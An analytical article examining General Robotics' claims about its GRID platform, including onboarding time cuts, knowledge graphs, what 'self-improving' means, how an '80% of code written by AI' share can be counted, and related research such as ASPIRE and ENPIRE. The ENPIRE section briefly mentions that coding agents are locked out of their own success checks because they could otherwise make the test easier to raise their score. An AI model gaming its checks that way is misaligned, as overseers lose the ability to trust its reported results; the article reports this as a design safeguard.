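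Pouring is a demanding choice because the published video methods don't handle liquids. *Dex-One2Many* rebuilds only rigid objects, and Oiu and colleagues' system cannot yet rebuild objects with hinges or other moving parts. A simulator can approximate a liquid with thousands of small particles, but a video doesn't show how easily the real liquid clings to the lip of the tube. Another option is to leave the liquid out of the simulation, teach the arm a steady tilt and use a camera to watch the level in the beaker. General Robotics did not disclose which method GRID used.

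Starting with easy versions of a task is a common way to train robots, but it carries a risk when an agent writes the program. Chen and colleagues found that agents tended to patch the program from the previous stage rather than reorganise it. If the early version relied on knowing exactly where everything was, that reliance could limit later versions. For example, a pouring program written for a beaker in a fixed place might work poorly once the beaker moves. The press release gives no success rate, number of pours or measure of spilled liquid, so it is hard to judge how far GRID got.

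A second example, which is not in the press release, is a laboratory workflow for two robot arms that reportedly took four hours to build. Using two arms makes the job harder because they have to avoid each other and one often has to wait for the other. The four-hour figure is consistent with Koetsier's account, in which a robot's first new task might take "a few hours" and later skills on the same platform as little as 10 to 15 minutes.

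These times are hard to reconcile with General Robotics' press release, which says that creating and deploying a new skill takes as little as two days. Perhaps the two days include training a new network and testing it thoroughly, while the two-arm workflow mainly combined skills that GRID already had. Or perhaps the 10 to 15 minutes cover only deployment, which is the word Koetsier uses. He also doesn't explain what "the same platform" means. GRID already had about a dozen customers, so he can hardly mean the first task anyone had tried on it. He may well mean the first task on a particular robot.

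### Why a later skill might take 15 minutes

General Robotics attributes such gains to knowledge graphs, which are databases that store items and the links between them. According to Jungco, GRID's graphs hold robot configurations, completed tasks, imported models, calibrations and failures. The 2025 version already recorded the code it ran and the results. A graph makes such records easier to reuse for a different job because an agent can follow the links.

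Suppose a depth camera fails to see a glass test tube. An agent learns to find the tube's coloured cap instead and work out where the rest of the tube is from its known length. A graph could link this fix to that camera, to glass objects and to the grasping skill. When another customer's robot has to pick up a glass vial, the agent looks up "glass" and "depth camera" and finds the fix in seconds. Without the graph, it might spend an hour repeating the same failures. This example is invented because General Robotics has not shown an entry from its graphs.

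*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a store of this kind. In one simulated task, a robot could see a radio on a table but kept failing to approach it. The agent read the log and found that each planned position was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the collision rules did not allow the robot to stand. It changed the program to try several directions, and the robot picked up the radio. The system saved the fix with the problem's symptoms and the conditions in which the fix applies. Before any fix enters the store, a fresh agent has to use it successfully on the original task, which should stop many bad fixes from spreading.

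With a library built from other tasks, ASPIRE succeeded on 31% of attempts at long tasks that were new to it, compared with 4% for the agent that Fu and colleagues had built. The two systems differ in other ways, so the library may not explain the whole gap. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave fixes from a simulated Franka arm to an agent programming a real robot with two arms of a different make. The agent had to do less debugging with the fixes than without them. This supports the central idea behind GRID's graphs, that a lesson from one robot can save work on another.

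Ren and colleagues measured how much faster an agent gets when it repeats a task with its own notes from the first attempt. Successes rose from 19 to 21 out of 24, and the average time fell by about a quarter, from 8.8 minutes to 6.7. GRID's drop from a few hours to 15 minutes is much larger. But Ren and colleagues' times exclude the work of building the simulated scene, and skipping that kind of preparation could explain most of GRID's gain.

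For example, suppose the first task takes four hours. The agent spends 90 minutes on calibration, 60 on building a simulation of the laboratory, 75 on training and 15 on installing and testing the skill. The next task uses the same arm in the same laboratory and needs only a slight variation on the trained skill, so the agent skips the first three steps and finishes in 15 minutes. The customer does save that time, but reusing a saved calibration file and a saved simulation would be enough to produce the saving, and engineers have reused both for decades.

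Later tasks may also be easier. A company demonstrating its product might show the robot pouring from a tube first, then moving the empty tube to a rack. The language model may have improved between the two tasks, or the company may have rented more computers. "As little as" describes the best case, so the typical later skill could take much longer.

A robot can learn a new skill quickly without remembering earlier jobs. *HOST* (2026) describes a robot that learns one from a single human video in 29 seconds on average, because its developers had already trained it to follow videos in general. It succeeds only 62% of the time, but its learning time is far shorter than the 10 minutes reported for GRID.

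How much GRID's graphs can help across customers also depends on what General Robotics is allowed to share. SiliconANGLE reports that customers' data and intellectual property remain walled off. General Robotics could pass on a fix for a common camera's driver, since it reveals little about anyone's business, but a carmaker may want to keep the best way to grip a particular part from its competitors. If most of the useful lessons are confidential in this way, each customer's robots will improve mainly from that customer's own experience.

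### Three meanings of "improves itself"

General Robotics describes GRID as a system that "continuously improves itself and every robot connected to it". This could mean three very different things: AI writes the platform's code, stored fixes speed up later jobs, or the system improves the language model doing the work.

The 80% figure concerns the platform's code. If an agent writes a driver for a new gripper and the company adds it to GRID, the platform gains a feature, but the agent doesn't get better at writing drivers. The evidence that AI-written code is added to GRID in this way is the company's own figure, which is plausible given how much code AI now writes elsewhere.

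Stored fixes are a stronger form of improvement, because work on one robot makes the next job easier. The 10-to-15-minute figure and the company's description of its graphs are relevant to this form. Lu and colleagues' results make it plausible that GRID improves somewhat this way, but they can't show how much, because GRID's graphs and tasks are different.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that GRID improves its language model. The agents in *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* mostly ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which GRID did not change. GRID may well train a small network to pour from a test tube, but that does not change the model that planned the training. Ren and colleagues' agent also improved without any change to its underlying model. If GRID did improve its language model, that model could then do a better job of the next round of improvements. People often have this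 possibility in mind when they talk about self-improving AI, but General Robotics has offered no evidence of it.

General Robotics acknowledges in its press release that GRID improves as the models and approaches it uses improve, so some of its gains can come from somebody else's work on the language model. These gains can be large. Lu and colleagues ran their main tests with Claude Opus 4.6, and when they switched to Opus 5.5, ASPIRE's average success on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-PRO reached 99%. If GRID's later jobs used a newer model than its earlier ones, the model's developer deserves some of the credit for the speed-up.

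The language model also affects how much an agent can learn from its failures. Chen and colleagues gave different models the same skills and kind of feedback. Four of them started with success rates between 43% and 45%. After two rounds of corrections, Claude Opus 5 reached 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64%, while GPT-6 Astra reached only 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 only 46%. The models that improved most tended to write more new code, while the others relied more on the skills they had been given. Li and colleagues' survey describes a test in which a library helped a weak model but held back a strong one. In that test, however, the strong model had to keep to the library, whereas Chen and colleagues let their agents rewrite theirs. A growing store of fixes will probably help GRID most if its agents can change those fixes.

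People still help improve the platform. Kapoor told Bishop that the technology magnifies what each engineer can do, which is a more modest claim than saying the system engineers itself. For example, when an engineer spots a bad calibration and the graph stores the correction, the next job gets faster because of what the engineer found.

### What would show that the gains compound

Kapoor says in the press release that GRID's intelligence "compounds", meaning that each deployment makes later ones faster. A single fall from four hours to 15 minutes can't establish this. If the second and twentieth tasks both take 15 minutes, GRID is reusing the set-up from the first task but not getting any faster after that. A better sign would be if the *first* task on each new robot took less time. If it took four hours on the tenth robot, two on the thirtieth and one on the hundredth, with tasks of similar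 difficulty, experience would be carrying over between robots.

General Robotics could test the graphs directly by giving the same agent the same task twice, once with the full graph and once with an empty one. Both runs should use the same language model and an equally well calibrated robot. The company would need to repeat this on a range of tasks new to GRID, in random order so that the later ones were not simply easier. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison on their two-armed robot, measuring how much text the model processed before its first success and how often the finished program worked.

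It would also help to know which stored fixes the agents used and how often an old one did harm. A saved calibration, for instance, is wrong once somebody has moved the camera. The records would need to include engineers' hours as well as elapsed time, because ten people helping for 15 minutes use as much labour as one person working for two and a half hours. They would also need to include jobs that agents gave up on or engineers finished by hand. If the company counted only the successes, GRID could appear to get faster because it abandoned more of the difficult tasks.

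## What exactly was cut by 99%?

The 99% figure refers to robot onboarding. Koetsier calls it "robot training time" in his headline, but his text reports a 99.7% cut in onboarding and a separate cut of nearly 98% in moving skills between kinds of robot. Neither figure measures the time needed to teach a robot something new.

An arm GRID has just onboarded can move on command, but it can't pour from a test tube. An engineer or an agent has to build that skill, and General Robotics lists the time for this separately in its press release. The table shows the four durations the company gives and the cuts they imply.

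| Work | Before | Now | Cut in calendar time | Cut in working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot onboarding | One month | As little as 2 hours | 99.7% | 98.75% |
| Model ingestion | Three days | As little as 20 minutes | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Skill transfer between form factors | Three days | As little as 1.5 hours | 97.9% | 93.75% |
| Creating and deploying a new skill | Not given | As little as two days | Unknown | Unknown |

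### Calendar time and working time

The size of the cut depends on whether you count calendar hours or working hours. Going from 30 days, or 720 hours, to two hours is a cut of 99.7%. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which makes the cut 98.75%. Similarly, three days is 72 calendar hours but only 24 working hours, so doing a skill transfer in 1.5 hours is a cut of either 97.9% or 93.75%.

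Koetsier's 99.7% and "nearly 98%" both match the reduction in calendar time, which suggests he used it, but neither he nor General Robotics published the calculation. The 99% in his headline fits either method.

The two methods differ more than the percentages suggest. A 99.7% cut in calendar time makes onboarding 360 times faster, while a 98.75% cut in working time makes it 80 times faster. Calendar time is the better measure for a factory manager waiting to use a robot, since the robot stands idle at night too. Working time is the better measure of engineering saved, because the engineers were probably off work for 560 of the 720 hours.

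As Jungco pointed out, the company did not say how long a new skill used to take, so the percentage cut can't be calculated. If two days were the result of a 99% cut, a new skill would previously have taken 200 days. For a 99.7% cut, it would have taken nearly two years. Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026) says the control software traditionally used in factories and warehouses often needs weeks or months of on-site programming. A drop from three months to two days would be a 97.8% cut, and a drop from six weeks would be a 95% cut. Either would be a big improvement, but General Robotics has not claimed either.

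The baseline for onboarding is not entirely clear either. Jungco's table of the same times labels the columns "Before GRID" and "With GRID", but GRID dates from 2023, and the press release credits the savings to its latest version. Kapoor told Bishop that "before this moment" the company had to send a team of experts. So the month is probably how long General Robotics' own engineers needed with an earlier version of GRID. A large integrator that has installed hundreds of arms from one manufacturer may well need much less than a month for the next one.

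Some of the speed may also predate Auto-Engineering. General Robotics' *General Robot Intelligence Development Platform*, the company's April 2026 homepage, promised adaptation in less than a day and prototype to deployment "in as little as 15 mins". That is close to the 10 to 15 minutes that Koetsier reports for later skills. The terms are too loose for an exact comparison, but a customer would want to know which times got shorter between April and September.

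### What "as little as" leaves out

"As little as two hours" describes the fastest case. Suppose, as an invented example, that GRID onboards ten robots, one in two hours, six in a day each and three in a week each. The company could truthfully advertise two hours, but the typical robot would take a day, a cut of 97% from a month, and the average would be 2.7 days, a cut of 91%. Auto-Engineering could therefore be very useful even if two hours is rare. But a customer planning a project needs the typical time and the spread, and General Robotics has published neither. It also hasn't disclosed how many robots it timed, so the two hours may come from a single robot.

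SiliconANGLE missed this distinction when it reported that skill transfer now takes "an hour and a half at most". The press release gives 1.5 hours as the shortest time. SiliconANGLE's version would mean that even a grasp moved from an arm to a humanoid would be ready within 90 minutes, which General Robotics never promised. SiliconANGLE also described the two hours as the time to get a new robot "into production", but a robot in production needs working skills and a tested place in the factory as well as a connection to GRID.

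The press release doesn't name the robot behind its best case of two hours, and that figure may depend heavily on which robot it was. Much of the work is linking GRID's standard commands to the manufacturer's own, which General Robotics had already done for the UR5e arm when it published *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* in October 2025. Universal Robots' larger UR10e uses the same control software, so an agent could reuse nearly all of the existing code and would mainly have to change the dimensions and limits and repeat the calibration. Doing that in two hours would be good but unsurprising. An arm from a manufacturer new to GRID, with poor documentation and an unusual hand, would be a much better test.

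The 20-minute figure for model ingestion is believable for a neural network with tidy published code, because putting it on a cloud server and writing its catalogue entry is mostly ordinary programming, which AI agents now do well. But where the internet connection is poor, the network may have to be shrunk to run on the robot itself, which the 2025 paper calls labour-intensive. Twenty minutes also seems too short to test whether a network can recognise a particular customer's parts.

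The 1.5 hours for skill transfer could be the time needed to transfer an object detector, which hardly depends on the robot's body, or a learned grasp, which is much harder to transfer to another robot. General Robotics did not specify which.

General Robotics has published more careful measurements before, when it tested how quickly commands reach a robot over a network. It averaged 1,000 messages for each method and repeated the test on a deliberately bad connection. With one method, the average delay between Seattle and a data centre in the western United States rose from 3.8 to 12.2 milliseconds. The company warned that the numbers depended on the equipment, the network and the location. The 2025 paper has no comparable measurements for onboarding or model ingestion, so there is no earlier record to check the "before" times against.

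### Waiting time, labour and computing

Elapsed time and labour can fall by different amounts. Suppose two engineers used to work full time for a month on one robot, or 320 hours in total. Now the agent finishes in two hours, but an engineer first spends 14 hours mounting the cameras, finding the manuals and setting safe limits, and then watches the agent work. Labour has fallen by 95% to 16 hours, which leaves 5% of the original labour rather than the 0.3% suggested by the 99.7% figure. General Robotics did not publish its engineers' hours, but Kapoor's description of engineers working faster with GRID implies that they still spend some time on the work.

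The comparison also depends on when each measurement started. Part of the old month may have been spent waiting for a cable, for permission to enter the site or for an answer from the manufacturer. An agent can't speed up a delivery. If the old time ran from the robot's delivery and the new one runs from when everything is plugged in, some of the improvement comes from measuring a shorter part of the process. Nothing suggests that General Robotics measured the two differently on purpose, but "one month" sounds like an estimate of the whole process and "two hours" like a timed result.

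Computing costs can go up while elapsed time goes down. In one of its 2025 tests, General Robotics ran a depth-estimating network on about five images a second. It then added a second network to label the contents of each image, and the rate stayed the same because the second network ran on an additional cloud processor. Agents can similarly test ten versions of a skill in ten simulators at once. If each test takes an hour, the customer waits one hour, but someone pays for ten hours of computing. That bill may still be small next to a month of engineers' salaries, but outsiders can't compare them because the press release includes no costs.

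### What it means for a whole project

Onboarding is one stage of putting a robot to work, so a 99.7% cut there saves a much smaller share of the total time. The example below assumes one robot, one new AI model and one new skill, with each stage starting when the previous one ends. The times for onboarding, model ingestion and the new skill (two days) come from the company. The other times are assumptions.

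| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | 30 days | 2 hours |
| Model ingestion | 3 days | 20 minutes |
| Building the skill | 10 days (assumed) | 2 days |
| Testing on site | 30 days (assumed) | 30 days (assumed) |
| Total | 73 days | About 32 days |

The project becomes 56% shorter. Nearly three-quarters of the saving comes from onboarding, the company's fastest step. Testing takes up almost all of the remaining time. Even if GRID did everything else instantly, testing would still take 30 days, which limits the cut to 59%. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take.

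The result depends on how long testing takes. With 90 days of testing, the total falls from 133 days to about 92, a cut of 31%. With 10 days, it falls from 53 days to about 12, a cut of 77%. Auto-Engineering might shorten testing too, since simulation can catch some faults before the robot reaches the site. But if a customer wants to see the robot work normal shifts for a month, faster software won't shorten that test.

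The difference between the best case and a more ordinary one matters much less here. Suppose onboarding takes five days instead of two hours, which is 60 times as long. The whole project then takes about 37 days instead of 32, and the cut is 49% instead of 56%. This customer saves far more time by cutting onboarding from a month to a week than by cutting it from a week to two hours.

Other companies also report quick early progress that leaves much of the project unfinished. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* credits Skild AI's robot model with reaching 60% to 80% "task performance" within hours of data collection. If "task performance" means the share of attempts that succeed, the robot still fails in 20% to 40% of them. Few factories could use such a robot without a person standing next to it, and the hours of data collection are a poor guide to how long it would take to remove the remaining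 failures.

### Why General Robotics concentrated on onboarding

The company had good reasons to work on this stage first. In its press release, it argues that robotics is held back by fragmented software and a shortage of engineers, most of whom are researchers. Kapoor told Bishop that sending experts to every customer was "clearly non-scalable". He also said that robot makers build good hardware but often don't know how to use it in a particular place, such as a shipping terminal. *Fortune*'s reporting on a different company supports the general complaint.

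For General Robotics, faster set-up matters more than the 73-day example suggests. A team that needs a month to connect each robot can connect 12 a year. If onboarding typically took a week, the same team could connect about 50, which would be a large gain for a company with about 50 employees. This holds even if each customer still spends a month or more on testing, because several customers can test at once while the team connects the next robot.

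Customers may also choose robots differently. A factory comparing three arms from different manufacturers would once have needed three months of one team's time to connect them, so it might have bought the arm its engineers already knew. If connecting each arm took a few hours, or even a few days, the factory could try the same job on all three before buying. Jungco makes a similar point about the wait between choosing a robot and testing it at work.

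A robot connected four weeks sooner can also start producing real-world data four weeks sooner. Hans Peter Brondmo, formerly chief executive of Everyday Robots, argues in the press release that robotics will advance "deployment-by-deployment", using real-world data that most companies are not set up to collect. How soon the robot can do useful work depends on how soon it gets the skill it needs, and General Robotics' own best time for that is two days.

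## What does it mean that AI wrote 80% of the code?

General Robotics' 80% claim is about the code for the platform, such as its robot drivers, cloud servers and skill catalogue, not the programs that agents write on GRID for a customer's robot. Koetsier doesn't report how the company calculated the figure, what period it covers, or which models wrote the code, and the press release doesn't mention the figure.

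### Four ways to count

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, bundles of changes that a colleague or a program checks before they are merged into the shared code. A company can count AI's share before merging, at merging or long afterwards, and the results can be very different.

Suppose a robotics company starts the year with 100,000 lines of handwritten code. Over six months, its engineers accept 54,000 lines from AI tools and type 6,000 themselves. Before merging, they delete 10,000 of the AI's lines and replace another 4,000 with their own. They then merge 40,000 AI lines and 10,000 human lines in 500 pull requests. AI wrote 300 of those pull requests.

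| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines as engineers accept or type them | 54,000 of 60,000 | 90% |
| Newly merged lines | 40,000 of 50,000 | 80% |
| Pull requests | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| Lines in the whole codebase | 40,000 of 150,000 | 27% |

Counting tests can raise the figure, because AI tools write a lot of them quickly. If 20,000 of the AI's merged lines and 1,000 of the engineers' are tests, excluding tests lowers the AI's share from 80% to 69%.

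Generated files can raise or lower the share of code credited to AI. Robotics software often contains many of them, because an ordinary program can turn a short definition of the messages between a camera and an arm into hundreds of lines of code. If the company merged another 30,000 such lines and counted them as not written by AI, the share would fall to 50%. If an AI agent ran the generator and got credit for its output, the share would rise to 87.5%.

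The share also depends on how a company counts AI code that engineers later rewrite. A company that tracks individual lines would credit the 4,000 replaced lines to its engineers. One that labels each change by its first author would credit them to AI, which makes AI's share 88%. Neither method measures how important an edit was. An engineer who corrects one wrong number in a 200-line program changes only half a percent of it, but the program may not have worked before the correction.

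The claim would be most impressive if it covered all of GRID's present code. In the example, even if AI had written every new line since January, it would have had to write 400,000 lines to account for 80% of the codebase. General Robotics started GRID in 2023, when most coding tools only completed what a programmer was typing. For AI to have written 80% of the whole platform, the company must have replaced or vastly outgrown its early code. That is possible, since the company has grown about tenfold since then. But technology companies usually quote a share of new code, and General Robotics may have done the same.

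### What other companies report

Google's reported share of new code generated by AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, adds that engineers have approved this code. The definition does not specify how much they rewrote before approving it.

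Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Microsoft's chief executive put the share of its code written by AI at about 30% in April 2025, and that Salesforce gave a similar number. Nolan doesn't define either number. Both are also too old to compare fairly with General Robotics' 80%, since Google's share rose from about 30% to 75% in the year after Microsoft's statement.

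Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most precise definition: the share of lines merged into production that the company's records can attribute to Claude. By this measure, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the records miss some of Claude's work, and the lines not attributed to Claude include generated files that no human typed. Its leaders have also said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

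The difference between those definitions caused a dispute in autumn 2025, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share was about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that engineers run once and throw away. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%.

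*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that Lopopolo's team built over five months without typing any of the application code, tests, documentation or configuration. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But the product was new, and the team had decided in advance to write none of it themselves.

Averages for the wider industry are lower. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026). *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Some companies outside the AI industry are far above these averages. *AI Writes Faster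 Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company where AI's share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026.

If General Robotics meant 80% of new code, the figure was high for the industry in September 2026 but not unusual for a young company that builds its product around AI agents. If it meant 80% of all the code in GRID, the figure is more striking, because Google's and Anthropic's figures cover only new code.

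### Twice the changes, 30% more releases

The company He and colleagues followed sells online customer support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, to remove anything that affected everyone, such as pressure from the target.

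Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI. In their main estimate, AI had raised a developer's output by about 50%. The gain was only about 12% when developers first used the tools, and output doubled after around nine months of use. Two other statistical methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither firmly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

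Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't go up either. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a company reverses only the mistakes it notices, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests.

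The gain was also larger in newer code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller increase could be chance. GRID is young enough to belong to the newer group.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether extra code turns into finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

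Developers who used all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, that the releases figure leaves out the agents that work alone because they can't publish software directly.

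Agents that work alongside a person raised the number of lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. If General Robotics counted lines, as Anthropic does, it used the measure that AI inflates most.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. They also found more new apps in most of the four app stores they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. Their study is a limited guide to GRID because it doesn't cover software that companies sell privately to other businesses, and it counts a release with one small fix the same as a release with fifty new features.

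### What an 80% share could mean for productivity

An 80% share is compatible with almost any change in output. The company produces five times as much code if its engineers write as much as before and AI adds the rest, but the same amount if AI only replaces four-fifths of what they wrote. If engineers at He and colleagues' company had kept writing as much as before, a 90% AI share would have meant a tenfold increase in code, but pull requests only doubled.

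Redwood Research pointed out that AI makes it easy to write code of very little value, which raises AI's share of the code without adding much useful output. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Anthropic employees reported in a staff survey that they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive.

The share of code that AI wrote doesn't measure the code's quality. Claude was already writing a large part of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code. By mid-2026, they thought it was about equal. Human code has plenty of faults too. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

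The 80% figure also doesn't show how much human oversight there was. A company where AI writes 80% of the code but engineers read every line has more oversight than one that writes most of its code by hand and checks none of it. Google's definition requires an engineer's approval, which Koetsier doesn't mention for GRID. But approval can involve very little review, and about half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company got a human approval without any comments.

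There is still a good case for taking such figures seriously. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes it from the *volume* of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Kwa asks how much more research this implies, using a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

M is the growth in code, β is the share of working time that people spent on coding before AI, and U is the growth in their total output. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. The reasoning is that people choose how to spend their time, so if extra code were nearly worthless, they would do something else instead. Kwa found that the answer barely changes with different assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work.

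The weak point in Kwa's result is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Adjusting for that lowers Kwa's result to about 2. He also considers that people may write unneeded code because writing code has become fun. His best guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

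General Robotics has published the share of code that AI wrote but not the total amount of code, so applying the formula to GRID takes some guesswork. If its engineers type as much code as before, M is 5, and U is 2.2 if coding used to take half their time. But robotics engineers also mount cameras, calibrate arms and run field tests. If coding took only a quarter of their time, U falls to 1.5. If they also type half as much code as they used to, it falls to about 1.3. Any of these gains would be useful to a small company, but all are far smaller than "80%" might suggest.

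The share may be better evidence of how much the company's engineers trust AI-written code. General Robotics sells agents that write the code to connect a robot, and a good part of GRID is code of that kind. If the company's own engineers merge AI-written drivers into a product that carmakers and port operators use, they presumably find the drivers good enough, which makes the short onboarding times more believable. The share would be stronger evidence if the company published the same measure for earlier dates, as Google has. A rise from, say, 20% to 80%, measured the same way each time, would show a real change in how its engineers work, even if the measure was crude.

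### When the code moves a machine

It also matters which 80% the AI wrote. Kwa suspects that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and a robot platform has plenty of both. A fault in one of GRID's dashboards would be a nuisance, but a fault in the code that limits an arm's speed, or stops the arm when the network connection drops, could hurt somebody. Such code might be only 5% of the platform, so AI could have written all or none of it and the total could still be 80%.

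Some mistakes in robot code are easy to catch. If a driver sends a joint angle of 90 degrees as the number 90 to an arm that uses radians, the command amounts to more than 14 full turns, and the arm's own controller should reject it. Smaller errors are more dangerous. If the code records a gripper as three centimetres shorter than it is, every command looks reasonable, but the arm drives the fingers into the table.

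An online software company can reverse a bad change in minutes, and its customers may notice nothing worse than a page that failed to load. General Robotics can reverse a change to GRID just as quickly, but that won't straighten a bent gripper. The platform's design also spreads mistakes. Because every arm of a given model relies on the same translation of GRID's commands, one faulty update could affect several customers at once. (A correction would reach them all just as fast.)

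The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe is probably tighter in robotics. A company can run thousands of ordinary software tests at once, but a physical arm runs one test at a time, at normal speed, often with a person standing by. Suppose a company's arms can test 20 changes a day, and its engineers used to write 15. If AI doubles that to 30, the number of changes tested rises by only a third, to 20, and the backlog grows by ten a day. The company can buy more arms, test some changes only in simulation, or send changes to customers with less testing.

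## Have others shown AI agents training robots?

Yes, in 2026 several research groups had AI agents train robots and published the results. The fullest demonstration is ENPIRE, a harness that lets coding agents run experiments on physical robots without a person resetting the table between attempts. Xiao, Xie and colleagues at Nvidia's GEAR robotics laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, described it in June in *ENPIRE* (2026).

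The idea is older than today's agents. When a robot learns by trial and error, somebody has to write a reward function, the code that scores each attempt. A robot can learn the wrong thing from a poor one. If it is rewarded for keeping its hand near a cup, for example, it may hover there and never pick the cup up. In 2023 a system called Eureka used a language model to write the reward function and revise it based on training statistics. Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning. In a later version, DrEureka, the model also chose how widely to vary the simulated physics, and the resulting walking skills worked on a real robot. The model still did all its revising in simulation, whereas ENPIRE runs the whole loop on real robot arms.

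### Getting a robot to reset its own experiment

ENPIRE has four modules. The environment module puts everything back after an attempt and checks whether the attempt worked. The rollout module runs the robot and records what happens. The policy improvement module trains or rewrites the policy. In the evolution module, agents read the logs and published research and decide what to change next.

The environment module comes first, and people help to build it. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures, and sets how accurately and quickly the code must tell them apart. An agent then writes that code. For pushing a pin into a hole 4 millimetres across, the code combined the camera's view of the pin and hole, the height of the gripper and the force on it. For fastening a zip tie, one camera could give a false positive, so the code uses two views to decide whether the strap has gone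 through the head, which takes less than 150 milliseconds.

The agent also writes a program that has the robot reset the task between attempts. After a graphics card goes into a motherboard, the arm finds the card, pulls it out while monitoring its grip, and carries it to a parking position. In the pin task, the reset program picks up a pin and holds it above the hole. Starting each attempt just before the difficult part saves a lot of time, but it also means the trained policy only has to insert the pin, while separate code fetches it.

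Safety limits matter more than usual here because the agents run commands without a person's approval and have unrestricted internet access. If an arm leaves its permitted area, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets. The gripper's force is also capped, so a badly aimed pin makes the arm stall instead of breaking something.

Once people are satisfied with the reset program and the check, the agents can no longer edit either one. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by making the test easier.

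### From an idea to the next attempt

Xiao and colleagues told the agents to reach 100% success over every run of 50 consecutive attempts. Each agent had its own robot station and copy of the training code. The agents shared their changes through Git, the standard tool for tracking code versions, so an improvement at one station could spread to the others.

The most successful idea in the published pin run, number 37, added a penalty for straying too far from demonstrated movements, a method known as behaviour-cloning regularisation. The agents had been training by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which can pull a policy away from movements that already work.

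To test an idea like this, an agent edits the training code and trains a new version of the policy. The robot picks up a pin and holds it over the hole. The policy then takes over, updating the arm's target position 30 times a second, and the check returns a one or a zero. The system saves the video, joint readings and result in a folder for that experiment, and the robot resets for the next attempt. After the attempts, the agent compares the success rate with earlier ones and decides whether to keep the change.

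Idea 37 raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. The agents then made smaller adjustments. Changing the weight of the penalty added 0.4 points, halving the number of examples in each training step added 0.9, and compensating for the arm's controller added 1.3. The ideas in the published run are numbered up to 86, and a few of them produced most of the progress.

A timeline on the web page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* attributes the largest gain, 12.5 points, to a step called "Re-evaluate", with no explanation. If the agents only tested the same policy again, chance changed the score more than any of their ideas did, and a gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise.

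### What the 99% success rate means

NVIDIA reports 99% success on five tasks: inserting pins, inserting graphics cards, fastening zip ties, cutting zip ties, and Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it. However, NVIDIA counts the robot as successful if it completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of success on each would reach 99%. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reported the 99% without mentioning this rule.

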